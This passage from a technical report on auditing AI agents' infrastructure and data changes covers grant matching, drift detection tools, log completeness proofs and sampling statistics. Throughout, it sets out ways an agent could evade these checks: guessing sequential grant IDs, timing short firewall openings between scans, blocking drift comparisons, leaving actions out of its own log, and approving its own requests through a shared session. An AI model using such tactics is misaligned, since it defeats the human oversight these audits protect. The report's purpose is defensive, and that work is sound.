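Clock error also affects the check that the grant came before the change. Suppose the authorization server stamps the grant at time a, the database stamps the change at time c, and their clocks never differ by more than δ. The grant certainly came first if a < c − δ, and the change certainly came first if a > c + δ. Between those limits, the timestamps don't show which came first. This hardly matters when a person gave the approval an hour before the change. But an automatic approval can take well under a second, and an agent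 may act as soon as it has the grant. With clocks up to three seconds apart, the order would be uncertain for almost every automatic approval.

The shop can avoid relying on clocks by making grant identifiers random. G-2207 is a poor identifier because an agent could guess that the next one will be G-2208 and attach it to a change before anyone approves the change. If the target system logs a long random identifier with the change, the authorization server must already have generated that identifier. Security protocols use random values, called nonces, for a similar purpose. Wilson and colleagues prove that unique, unpredictable nonces can protect against replayed messages.

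Late log entries can cause missed changes as well as false alarms. Some audit logs take up to a day to deliver an entry. If the shop reconciles Monday's changes just after midnight and Tuesday's the night after, both runs could miss a Monday change whose entry arrives on Tuesday morning. The shop should rerun each period once the longest normal delay has passed, and carry open items forward as the 1989 workshop on the Clark-Wilson model suggested. A late grant is more suspicious than a late log entry, because somebody may have backdated it. The time the separate store received the grant is better evidence than the time written inside it.

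Counting causes false alarms too. One request to a gateway can legitimately produce several database statements, so a program that requires one receipt per statement will report bypasses that never happened. Doğru has the operator declare how many statements one request may produce, but if that number is too high, unapproved statements can go undetected among the approved ones. Doğru's own procedure matches receipts to statements only by table, so one receipt naming the orders table can clear any number of statements against that table in the same period. Doğru acknowledges this in the draft and forbids presenting the result as showing that every statement had a receipt.

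### How large the unexplained residue can be

Hospitals have tried something like this on real data at a much larger scale. They log every time an employee opens a patient's record, but they rarely have an approval for each access. Detailed access rules are hard to maintain when medical students may change departments every week, and rules that are too strict can interfere with care. Hospitals therefore often give access to many more people than need it and rely on the log to catch misuse.

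In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) looked elsewhere in the hospital's database for the reason behind each access to a patient's record. For example, Alice's appointment with Dr. Dave explains why he opened her record. They turned such reasons into templates, each a database query that links the patient to the employee through other tables. Matching accesses to explanations is much the same problem as matching changes to approvals, although these accesses are not consequential changes and an explanation is weaker than a grant.

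They tested the templates on one week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Simple templates, based on appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses by the same person, explained 90% of accesses. Most of that came from the last template, which uses Dr. Dave's first look at a record to explain his second. Templates based on appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses, which are the ones an auditor should care about most.

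The main problem was missing data. An appointment names the doctor but not the nurse who works with the doctor. The researchers therefore used six days of the log to infer which employees worked together, and tested the result on the seventh day. The templates then explained over 94% of all accesses. If that rate held for the whole week, as many as 270,000 accesses would have no explanation, too many for a compliance office to investigate one by one.

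Most of those accesses were probably innocent. The four departments with the most unexplained accesses included anesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital. The data didn't record why each nurse had treated a patient. Earlier in the study, the researchers had found many unexplained accesses by radiology, pathology and pharmacy staff, and asked the hospital for its laboratory, medication and radiology orders. With that data, the shortest templates explained 34% of first accesses on the seventh day, up from 13%.

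A company whose agents attach a grant identifier to every change should do far better than this. One that has to reconstruct approvals from tickets, calendars and chat messages is much closer to the hospital's position, and should expect its first reconciliation to produce a long list of unmatched changes. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data Exchange* (2026) lists limited context in logs and a lack of validated metrics among the gaps that this early auditing research revealed.

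### Grants that match too much

The easiest way to leave fewer log entries unexplained is to make the explanations broader, and Fabbri and LeFevre measured how much this reduces precision. They created a fake log the same size as the real one by pairing employees and patients at random, then mixed the two logs. A good template should explain the real accesses and leave the fake ones unexplained. They defined precision as the share of explained accesses that are real.

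When the researchers treated the whole hospital as one team, the templates explained 81% of first accesses on the seventh day, but precision was lower because anybody's appointment with a patient could explain anybody else's access. Splitting employees into large teams gave a precision of about 93%. Adding the laboratory, medication and radiology data helped explain real accesses but also made random ones easier to explain. Precision with the same teams fell to 66%, so about a third of the explained accesses were fake.

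A broad grant has the same effect on reconciliation, and the shop can measure it with its own fake log. It could copy the week's real changes, shuffle the order numbers, amounts and targets among them, and run the copies through the matching program. Grants for specific changes should match almost none of the shuffled copies. If half of them match a grant, a low number of unmatched changes in the real log is weak evidence that those changes were authorized, and the shop should look at which grants the copies matched. Random copies are an easy test, because an agent that misuses a broad grant will probably make changes that look much more like approved ones.

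## Comparing running infrastructure with its approved definition

So far the shop's auditor has started from a log of changes and looked for a grant that authorized each one. For servers, networks and firewalls, the auditor can also start from an approved description of how they should be configured. Any difference between that description and the running system is worth investigating, even if no log recorded the change that caused it.

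### Infrastructure as code

Engineers who use infrastructure as code describe their servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a program such as Terraform builds what the files describe. To add a firewall rule, an engineer edits a file instead of clicking through the cloud provider's website. Colleagues can review the edit before it takes effect, and version control keeps the earlier versions.

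Engineers sometimes change a running system without going through the files that define it. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with a major cloud provider, that engineers do this to fix outages quickly, try out performance settings, and turn on extra logging while they debug. If nobody updates the files afterwards, the system's actual state differs from its approved definition, which is called drift.

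Suppose the definition of the firewall in front of the orders database has a single rule, which allows port 5432 from address 10.4.8.20. Drift detection works like this:

1. The tool reads the approved definition and finds one rule.
2. It asks the cloud provider's API for the firewall's actual rules and gets two. The second allows port 5432 from every address.
3. It compares the two lists.
4. It reports the extra rule.

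If D is the set of attributes that the definition sets, d(a) is the defined value of attribute a, and s(a) is its actual value, then

drift = {a ∈ D : s(a) ≠ d(a)}.

A change to an attribute outside D doesn't count as drift, so drift excludes changes to any resource without a definition and to any setting that a definition doesn't mention.

### How three common tools do it

#### Terraform

Terraform keeps its snapshot in a state file, which lists the resources it manages and their last known attributes. When Terraform makes a plan, it queries the cloud provider about each resource in that file and no others.

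In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift*, Terraform builds a server with a firewall group that allows remote login. The user then creates a second group outside Terraform, opens port 8080 in it to the whole internet, and replaces the server's original group with it. A "refresh-only" plan, which lists outside changes without proposing to undo them, shows one group identifier replacing another. It doesn't list the open port, because the new group isn't in the state file. If the user had attached the new group only to a server that Terraform doesn't manage, the plan would have shown nothing.

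According to IBM's support page *New Feature*, ordinary plans since version 1.2 have shown outside changes only when they relate to something the plan would modify. An auditor should therefore ask for the refresh-only plan, since an ordinary plan can leave out more of these changes.

Engineers can also tell Terraform to ignore some or all attributes when it plans updates, as HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains. In an example from HashiCorp's older guide, *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, a server's disk image differs from the definition, but Terraform prints "No changes. Infrastructure is up-to-date." Such a setting is reasonable when another program legitimately manages the attribute, but it is still an exclusion rule, and somebody should approve it like any other.

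HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, can run the comparison automatically. The January 2024 edition of HashiCorp's *Health* page gave an interval of about four hours between comparisons. The current edition gives no interval, but states that a new Terraform run cancels a comparison in progress and that a failed run pauses comparisons until a later run succeeds. An agent that runs Terraform every few minutes could therefore keep comparisons from finishing just by doing its normal work. An auditor should check when the last comparison finished as well as what it found.

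Newer versions of Terraform can search for resources that Terraform doesn't manage. HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* says that each query covers one type of resource, that the cloud provider's plugin must support that type, and that a query returns at most 100 results unless the user raises the limit. A company with 140 servers could therefore miss 40 of them if it kept the default limit. Some commercial tools scan the whole cloud account instead, but Yang and colleagues point out that this takes constant API calls and can run into the provider's limits.

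#### CloudFormation

CloudFormation is the equivalent tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It manages resources in groups called stacks, each defined by a template. According to AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection*, CloudFormation checks only the properties that the template or its parameters explicitly set. If the template relies on a default, somebody can change that setting and CloudFormation won't report it as drift. AWS advises writing the value into the template even when it equals the default.

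CloudFormation's check on a stack also skips any stacks nested inside it. It can't compare passwords, which AWS services don't return, or the source code of Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand). The label "IN_SYNC" is probably the most misleading result for an auditor, because it means only that every resource CloudFormation can check matches the template. A stack with no such resources gets the same label.

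CloudFormation can also report drift where there is none, such as when the template gives a size as 1024 MB and the service gives it as 1 GB.

Until recently, a CloudFormation deployment could also leave drift in place without showing it. Its preview compared the new template only with the previous one, so if both had the same firewall rule, the preview showed no change even when somebody had since altered the live rule. AWS introduced previews that also check the live configuration in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* describes a three-way comparison between the live configuration, the last deployed template and the new template, which lets an engineer see when a deployment would undo an emergency fix made to the live configuration.

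#### Argo CD

In GitOps, teams keep the approved definition in a Git repository, and a program called a controller compares it with the running system. Argo CD does this for Kubernetes and checks for differences every three minutes by default, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*.

By default, Argo CD doesn't undo changes that somebody made directly to the running system or delete resources that somebody removed from Git, even with automatic updates switched on. Teams can enable both behaviors.

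Argo CD's *Orphaned Resources Monitoring* describes an optional feature that finds resources belonging to no Argo CD application, but warns that it can slow the controller down considerably. Teams can exclude individual fields from the comparison, such as the number of running copies of a program, which an autoscaler may change throughout the day.

### Drift and authorization are different things

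A drift report compares the running infrastructure with its approved definition, not with the record of authorizations, so it can flag authorized changes and miss unauthorized ones.

| What happened | Authorized? | Drift? | If the shop treats drift as proof of an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel approves an edit to the definition, and Terraform applies it | Yes | No | Correct |
| Daniel approves an urgent fix, and the agent makes it directly on the firewall | Yes | Yes | False alarm |
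| The agent opens a port directly on the firewall without approval | No | Yes | Correct |
| The agent edits the definition without approval, and Terraform applies the edit | No | No | Missed |

The false alarm takes up some of the shop's time, but the missed change is much worse because every later scan will show that the firewall matches its definition. If an engineer notices the open port and closes it by hand, the scan will report the fix as drift, and Terraform may reopen the port the next time it runs.

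The shop therefore needs a control point for changes to the definition too, such as mandatory review on the main branch. The scan should compare the system with the last version that has a valid approval, identified by its commit digest, even if a newer version exists.

Drift can also occur when nobody has changed anything. In an example from *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026), a fault at the cloud provider creates a server without its firewall group, but Terraform reports success. The auditor won't find a grant for omitting the group because nobody decided to omit it.

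### What snapshots miss

Drift detection compares periodic copies, so it can miss a change that somebody reverses before the next scan. Suppose scans run every T hours and a change lasts L hours, where L is less than T. If the change starts at a random time, the next scan detects it only if it started during the L hours before that scan, so the probability of detection is L/T. If L is at least T, a scan that covers the changed attribute is certain to detect the change.

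| Time between scans | Chance of seeing a 15-minute change |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1% |
| 4 hours | 6% |
| 1 hour | 25% |
| 3 minutes | 100% |

With daily scans, an agent could open the firewall for 15 minutes at a random time every day and still have a better than even chance of going unnoticed for two months. Agents work fast, so 15 minutes is more than enough time to copy a customer list.

The formula assumes that the timing of a change is unrelated to the timing of the scans. A job that runs at the same time every day might coincide with a scan every time or never, and somebody who knows the scan schedule could avoid the scans. Scanning at random times prevents that. If the scans are independent and average one an hour, the chance of seeing a 15-minute change falls from 25% to 22%, because some gaps are longer than an hour.

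More frequent scans help, but the shop also needs an event log from the target system, which should record both the opening and the closing of the port. The auditor can then check the scans and the log against each other. If the log contains a change that no scan detected, somebody probably reversed it before the next scan, and the auditor should find out what happened while it was in effect. If a scan finds a difference that no log entry explains, the log is probably incomplete.

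### Reconstructing drift from API records

Yang and colleagues built a system, NSync, that starts from such a log. Whether an engineer uses Terraform, a command line or a web page, the change ends in a call to the cloud provider's API, and the provider can record the call. AWS does this in a service called CloudTrail. NSync uses the record to update the Terraform files so that they describe the infrastructure as it now is:

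1. It discards calls that only read data, and keeps only the successful attempt when a call was retried.
2. A language model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a particular resource. The names of the calls can be misleading. For example, "CreateTags" updates an existing resource.
3. Fixed rules reduce the calls to their net effect. If somebody attached a disk and then detached it, the two calls cancel out.
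4. An AI agent edits the Terraform files and checks the result with read-only tools, because a trial run could damage the live system.

The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. Most logged events were irrelevant. Even in the smallest project, a case averaged about 183 events, of which fewer than ten changed anything.

On a single attempt, NSync produced a correct update in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a general-purpose agent. With three attempts, at least one was correct in 97% of cases for NSync and 71% for the general-purpose agent. The single-attempt figures are more relevant to a company, which wouldn't have the researchers' answer key to show which of the three attempts was right. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

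The researchers created the drift by applying altered Terraform files, which let them check the answers automatically. The logs therefore came from Terraform and may be tidier than those left by an engineer trying several fixes during an outage.

The API record is a good source for an auditor, but NSync's cleaned-up version isn't, because NSync removes timestamps and treats account information as noise. An auditor needs both to match a change to a grant. The rules in step 3 also drop the records of a server that somebody created and later deleted, which is the kind of change that snapshots miss. The shop should keep the original log and reconcile against that.

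### When a tool silently returns a wrong answer

A scan also depends on the tools that read the system. A tool might return an empty list because there is nothing to report, or because the request failed without an error message. An AI agent that relies on this tool could mistake one for the other.

Abuzakuk and colleagues designed RIVA to address this problem. One agent decides which property to check, and another finds ways to check it. The first agent cannot reach a conclusion until the second has used K different tools to check the same property. With K = 2, for example, the agents might read a program's log through the usual command and then open the log file directly on the machine.

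The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect, locate and diagnose faults in a simulated cloud service. They set one tool, which read either logs or performance metrics, to return empty text.

| Agent | All tools working | Faulty log tool | Faulty metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
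| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a faulty tool, RIVA raised the average success rate from 27.3% to 50.0%. However, faulty tools barely affected the ordinary agent's average, and RIVA did better with faulty tools than with working ones, so the experiment is weak evidence that RIVA succeeds by spotting bad output. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain with working tools to dividing the work between two agents. But RIVA with K = 1 divides the work the same way and gained nothing, so the second check seems to matter.

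The zeros for K = 3 occurred because AIOpsLab rarely offers three different ways to check the same thing, so the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps. A company that requires several independent checks should decide beforehand what happens when only one is available. The sensible result is "not verified", which an auditor can follow up.

A success rate of 50% is far too low for audit evidence, and the benchmark tests fault diagnosis more than comparison of infrastructure with its definition. For now, an ordinary program should probably do the comparison, with an AI agent helping to investigate the differences.

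### Filtering the alerts

Large organizations can get more drift alerts than anyone can read. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents tfdrift, a tool that sorts Terraform drift into four levels of severity. Changes to access rules and encryption keys are critical, changes to computing capacity and databases are high, and changes to labels and descriptions are low. Changes that match no rule are medium.

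Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in a test environment with 847 resources. Showing only the changes that tfdrift rated critical or high cut alerts from 62 to 17, a reduction of 73%. The paper reports that this filter kept 94% of the security-relevant changes, but its own count is seven out of eight, or 87.5%. The filter missed the eighth because tfdrift had rated it medium. That change was to the runtime of a Lambda function, the software that executes the function's code.

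One miss in eight is too little data to estimate the miss rate reliably. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 53%, and Bhagvanthakur describes the result as directional. Even if the filter missed only 6%, the shop could not use the filtered list to claim that every change was authorized, because one of the hidden changes might have been unauthorized.

A change's severity rating is also a poor guide to whether the change was authorized. A change to an access rule is rated critical even when it is approved and harmless. AWS mentions access control systems that use a resource's labels, which it calls tags, to decide who may use the resource. In a company with such a system, an unapproved label change that tfdrift rates low could give somebody access to the customer database.

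The shop can still use the filter to decide what a person looks at first, as long as a program matches every change, including those rated low, to a grant.

Failed scans may leave a larger gap than the filter does. At first, tfdrift could not scan 80% of Bhagvanthakur's workspaces (separately managed sets of Terraform resources) because their settings files were missing. Once tfdrift could find those files, the success rate rose to 85%. At that rate, an organization would still have no drift results for 15% of its workspaces, so a report of zero alerts should always state how many scans succeeded.

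### Reverting drift or adopting it

Once the shop has found drift, it can change the system back to match the definition, or change the definition to match the system. HashiCorp's documentation describes both options.

Automatic reversion limits how long an unauthorized change lasts. With Argo CD's self-healing option enabled, the controller can correct a change soon after detecting it. A lasting change therefore requires changing the approved files, so they remain the authoritative definition of the system.

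However, the controller can't distinguish an attack from an emergency fix. If the agent blocks a range of addresses at 03:12 to keep the website up, automatic reversion could unblock them a few minutes later. Reverting can also be destructive. Some attributes can't be changed on an existing resource, so Terraform deletes the resource and builds a new one, which could be disastrous for a database.

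Reverting a change doesn't undo its consequences, and it removes the evidence from the running system. If a firewall was open for three minutes, somebody may have copied data through it, and the next scan will find nothing wrong. The controller should therefore save the drifted values and the time before it corrects them, and the reconciliation should still list the change as unmatched after it has been reverted.

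Adoption is the better choice when the change was useful. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user keeps the new firewall group by adding it to the definition and importing it into the state file. Terraform then manages both groups, and later scans report no drift. Similarly, if an engineer updates a CloudFormation template to match the live resource, AWS's new previews let CloudFormation reset the drift status without changing the resource.

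Adoption can make an unapproved change look approved. Suppose the agent opens the database port to the whole internet on Tuesday night without a grant. On Wednesday morning, a tool like NSync prepares 40 updates to make the definition match the running system, and Maria approves them all as housekeeping. The open port is now in a signed and reviewed commit. When an auditor checks in March, the firewall matches the definition and the records show that Maria approved the rule.

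Yang and colleagues designed NSync to adopt all the drift it finds, and they leave the question of which changes to keep to future work. That is reasonable for a tool meant to keep files accurate. In an audit, though, deciding which changes to keep is the most important step, and automating the other steps makes it easier to skip.

The shop can prevent this by reconciling the change at the time it happened. Maria's approval came too late to be a grant, as did Daniel's approval of the emergency block. The commit message should record this and name the original change, and the reviewer should see the actual effect ("port 5432 open to every address") instead of a general note about fixing drift. Reviewing each adopted change takes longer than approving 40 at once, but most of them should already have a grant, and a program can pick out the ones that don't.

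### Checking the programs that are running

An infrastructure definition may specify which program should run on a server, but the shop also needs to know that the program was built from approved source code. Google developed Binary Authorization for this purpose. Google uses one version for its own services and offers another to its cloud customers.

The customer version works with container images, which package a program with the files it needs. A digest identifies each image. After building an image, the build system can sign a statement, called an attestation, that it built the image with this digest from a particular commit. Another attestation can confirm that the required people reviewed that commit. When somebody tries to deploy the image, Binary Authorization checks it against the organization's policy and blocks the deployment if a required attestation is missing.

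This procedure uses digests to match the running image to a build, the build to a commit, and the commit to a review. As with a saved Terraform plan, a program altered after the build no longer matches its approval.

A check at deployment covers only that moment. The organization may later withdraw its trust in a build system, or somebody may have used the emergency override that lets an image run without the usual attestations. Binary Authorization can also check images that are already running and log any that violate the current policy. This continuous check doesn't stop the programs, so somebody has to read the log and act on it. A program that runs only briefly may finish before the next check, just as a short-lived change can be made and undone between two drift scans.

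Binary Authorization also doesn't flag new code that an AI agent writes and runs. The agent's harness may run from a properly reviewed and attested image, and that image's digest stays the same when the agent writes a script and runs it a minute later. The shop still has to check that a grant covers each change the script makes.

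## What the records can and cannot prove

The shop now has an effect record, an authorization record and regular scans of its infrastructure. The conclusion its auditor can draw from them depends a good deal on how the shop words its claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026) sets out what such a claim must specify and proves that some kinds of record can never support it.

### What a claim has to specify

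Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an AI agent auditable if whoever makes it specifies four things before anybody reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition. "A person approves every external email" sounds more precise, but it also leaves out the policy version, the period and the records.

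The auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope violated the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the grant was never issued or was issued but not logged.

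Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that the log never includes, nobody can determine from that log whether the policy was followed, however many events it holds. For example, a log of a million refunds that omits the amounts can't show whether each refund was under €50.

### One email claim in five states

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to an invented firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Its policy, P-7 version 3, requires a grant for each external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email.

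The auditable version of the claim is that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with this policy. To check this, the auditor needs the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

The March claim is narrower than the firm's original claim because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once. Even if the auditor finds it supported, the firm can't say that a person approves every external email.

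| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | Three records that agree about email tx-19 | tx-19 complied |
| C | A delivery record and a click in the agent's chat window for tx-23, but no grant | tx-23 violated the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | An agent log entry for tx-31 that names no grant, and no server log for that hour | tx-31 undecidable |
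| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Fourth email undecidable |

In state A, the configuration shows that the agent could email any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. It doesn't show what the agent sent.

In state B, the authorization server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's digest match in all three logs. This is strong evidence about one email, but the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March to support the claim.

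In state C, the agent's software logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the server's log has no grant for the email. If that log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued one, this email alone disproves the March claim. The user may still have wanted to send the email.

In state D, the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues say that reporting a violation would be an error, because the grant may have existed. He and Yu treat missing evidence as an authorization failure, so under their rule the firm would report a violation. A firm can accommodate both views by adopting a separate policy that every grant must remain retrievable. Losing the log then violates that policy, while compliance with P-7 remains undecidable.

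In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The valid signatures don't help the auditor tell which happened. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could probably tell.

### Two histories with the same records

Zhao and colleagues call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, and consider two possible histories of March:

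- The agent sent emails a and b, each with a valid grant, and logged both.
- The agent sent a and b with valid grants and logged both, but also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log.

The auditor reads the same log either way, so a rule must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". This is the same-records lemma. Zhao and colleagues derive three further limits from it by finding other pairs of histories with identical records.

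The limit on coverage applies when an agent could always have committed one more violation without changing any independent record. In any history where the claim is true, the agent could have committed such a violation and left it out of its own log. The claim would then be false but the records would be the same, so no sound rule can ever return "supported". A gateway log avoids this limit if it would have shown email c.

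Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email's recipient and attachment, but only the agent's software recorded the approval. That record can't prove the email was authorized, because the software could have logged a click when nobody approved the email. A record from the authorization server is also insufficient if it leaves out the recipient, because the person may have approved sending the file to somebody else.

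The third limit is that signatures and digests can protect the integrity of an agent's log without proving that the log is complete. They remain valid when an entry is omitted, as in the false logs that Dai and colleagues tested, so they don't help an auditor distinguish a log with omissions from a complete one.

Proving the claim false is much easier. Suppose the gateway's records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. In every history that fits those records, the agent sent the email without a grant, so the claim is false even if the firm has lost every other record from March.

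The auditor can refute the claim with one email and the relevant part of the grant log. To support it, the auditor needs records that would have shown any violation within the scope. A company that reports no exceptions should be able to explain why it would have found them if there had been any.

The three limits give only necessary conditions. Zhao and colleagues note that support also requires something like a gateway that no action can bypass, so reconciliation doesn't remove the need for an argument about the routes an action can take.

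### Which assumptions are doubtful

The proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions from its log but never logs an action it didn't take. Few companies would deliberately log violations they didn't commit, but a software bug could log an action that never happened. In state C, the auditor relies partly on the agent's log to establish that the agent sent tx-23, so a false entry could produce a false contradiction. Dropping the assumption doesn't make any unsupported claim supported, because it only adds histories that fit the same records.

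The model also depends on independent writers accurately recording whatever passes through them. *The Theory and Practice of Correct Audit Logging* (Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka, 2015) points out that programmers usually add logging code by hand, so the log can be wrong even if the method for auditing it is rigorous. The paper proposes rewriting programs automatically so that the resulting logs are provably correct and complete. A customer of a commercial cloud service can't rewrite the provider's software this way.

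A contradiction depends on the grant log being complete, but a log can silently lose approvals, as Jing's ledger did. Before reporting a contradiction, the auditor should ask the approver for any other evidence of the grant.

The most doubtful assumption for agents is probably that the account's holder gave every approval recorded under a signed-in account. An agent that shares Maria's browser session might be able to click "Approve" itself. Every email would then match a grant, and the auditor would wrongly find the claim supported. Sending the request to Maria's phone makes it harder for the agent to approve its own request.

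Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the method, and they invented the email records as a teaching example. The proofs don't depend on those records, but nobody has measured how often auditors using the method reach the right verdict.

### Faults that nobody honest can see

A similar limit applies in networks whose members don't trust each other. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), each computer keeps a hash-chained log of its messages and attaches a signed digest of the log to every message it sends. If it later rewrites the log, the other computers can prove that it did. Some of them, called witnesses, regularly fetch the log and replay its inputs through a correct copy of the software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the witnesses have proof of a fault.

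PeerReview can detect a fault only if it affects a correct computer, either directly or through a chain of messages. In one example, computer C breaks the rules by asking computer B for more storage without first releasing what it already has. B sees this but colludes with C and doesn't report it. Computer A follows the rules, but the only message it sees is a correct one from B, so it can't expose C.

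Haeberlen and colleagues argue that a fault no correct computer can observe has little practical relevance, because the faulty computers are behaving correctly as far as the others can tell. This argument is reasonable for shared storage but less convincing for AI agents. An agent that copies the shop's customer list to an outsider harms customers who never receive a message about it.

PeerReview distinguishes a computer that doesn't respond from one with a proven fault. It treats the unresponsive computer as only "suspected", because a slow computer looks the same from outside as one that is ignoring requests. Other computers can stop working with it until it responds. The shop could likewise suspend an agent whose records are missing, without accusing anybody of a violation.

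Replay works only if the software is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. AI models often aren't, so a witness couldn't check an agent by running it again. But the shop's control point can be deterministic, and an outsider could then replay its decisions.

The guarantee also requires at least one correct computer among each computer and its witnesses. If up to 100 of 1,000 computers may be faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses to make this certain. If the operators accept a 0.1% chance that some computer has only faulty witnesses, the paper's formula gives six witnesses per computer. The smaller number assumes that faulty computers are spread at random among the witnesses, which may not be true if one team runs all six, because they could easily fail together.

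### Listing what remains undecided

An undecidable verdict is more useful if it comes with a list of what the auditor still needs. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, produce such a list automatically. Their method marks each basic statement, such as "Ann consented to this message", as true, false or unknown according to the log. An algorithm then checks as much of the policy as it can and returns the rest, called the residual policy. If L is the log and φ the policy,

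φ′ = reduce(L, φ),

where φ′ is the residual. When more information arrives, the auditor runs the algorithm again on φ′.

Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that the residual policy φ′ contains only statements the log can't settle, and that any later version of the log satisfies the original policy φ if and only if it satisfies φ′.

If the firm had never sent tx-23, the residual for March would be roughly "A grant covered tx-31, and either a grant covered the fourth email or the agent didn't send it." From this, the auditor knows what to look for. The residual must also apply the policy to any email that turns up later, for example when somebody merges in a second mail server's log. A claim about every email therefore can't become true until the auditor knows that the log is complete, but it can become false at any time. If tx-23 is in the log with no grant, the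 whole residual is "false".

Some of the unknowns need a person's judgment. In one policy from the paper, a hospital may send a patient's records to the patient's doctor for treatment. A program can look up who the doctor is, but a person may have to decide whether the purpose counts as treatment. The researchers also analyzed the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which has 84 clauses on sending information. They estimated that a program could settle every basic statement in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the statements in each of another 24. In each of the remaining 43, a person would need to settle more than a fifth of the statements.

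*Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) describes an implementation of the algorithm that was fast enough for practical use, though the test used simulated logs.

### What a clean sample shows

A program can match every change to a grant, but when a person must judge each match, the auditor may only have time to check a sample. Suppose the shop's effect record has 100,000 changes, and the auditor picks 300 at random and finds a valid grant for each.

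If a fraction p of all changes lack a valid grant, the chance of finding none of them in the sample is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of changes lack a valid grant, which still allows 1,000 unauthorized changes.

The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three: if an event never occurs in n random cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* applies the rule to large datasets. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes the same point to surgeons who claim zero deaths in a series of operations, and it credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

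Sampling is a poor way to test a claim about every change, because it easily misses rare exceptions. If ten of the 100,000 changes were unauthorized, a sample of 300 would miss all ten about 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check about 26,000 changes, or 95,000 if only one were unauthorized.

The 1% limit also assumes that the auditor recognizes every exception in the sample. If the auditor would notice only half of them, the limit rises to about 2%. When a medical trial records no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to an audit that finds no exceptions.

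The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, requires that every item have a chance of selection, so the shop's engineers can't choose the 300 changes. If documents are missing for some items, the auditor considers whether counting those items as errors would change the conclusion. Suppose the shop can't produce the grants for four of the 300 changes. Counting those four changes as exceptions raises the 95% limit to about 3%. If the shop had promised an exception rate below 2%, the auditor would need other evidence about those four.

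A sample can't reveal changes that are missing from the list it came from. PCAOB suggests looking for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents, which can show goods that left without a recorded sale. The shop could likewise take 300 refunds from its bank statements and look for each one in the effect record. If the auditor samples only the effect record, the same-records lemma still applies, because two histories with identical records also produce identical samples.

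### Planting test changes

The shop can also use test changes to measure how well it detects unauthorized ones. Suppose someone outside the audited team makes 60 harmless changes without grants, at random times, and keeps a private list of them, and the reconciliation reports all 60.

If the true detection rate is d, the chance of detecting all 60 changes is d⁶⁰, which is 5% when d is about 95%. So the shop can be 95% confident that it detects more than about 95% of such changes. By the same calculation, Salas's eight detections out of eight would support only a rate above about 69%, even if the planted bypasses were typical of real ones.

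At a detection rate of 95%, reconciliation would miss a real bypass one time in 20, and it would miss both of two independent bypasses one time in 400. A reconciliation that finds nothing is much better evidence if it comes with test results like these.

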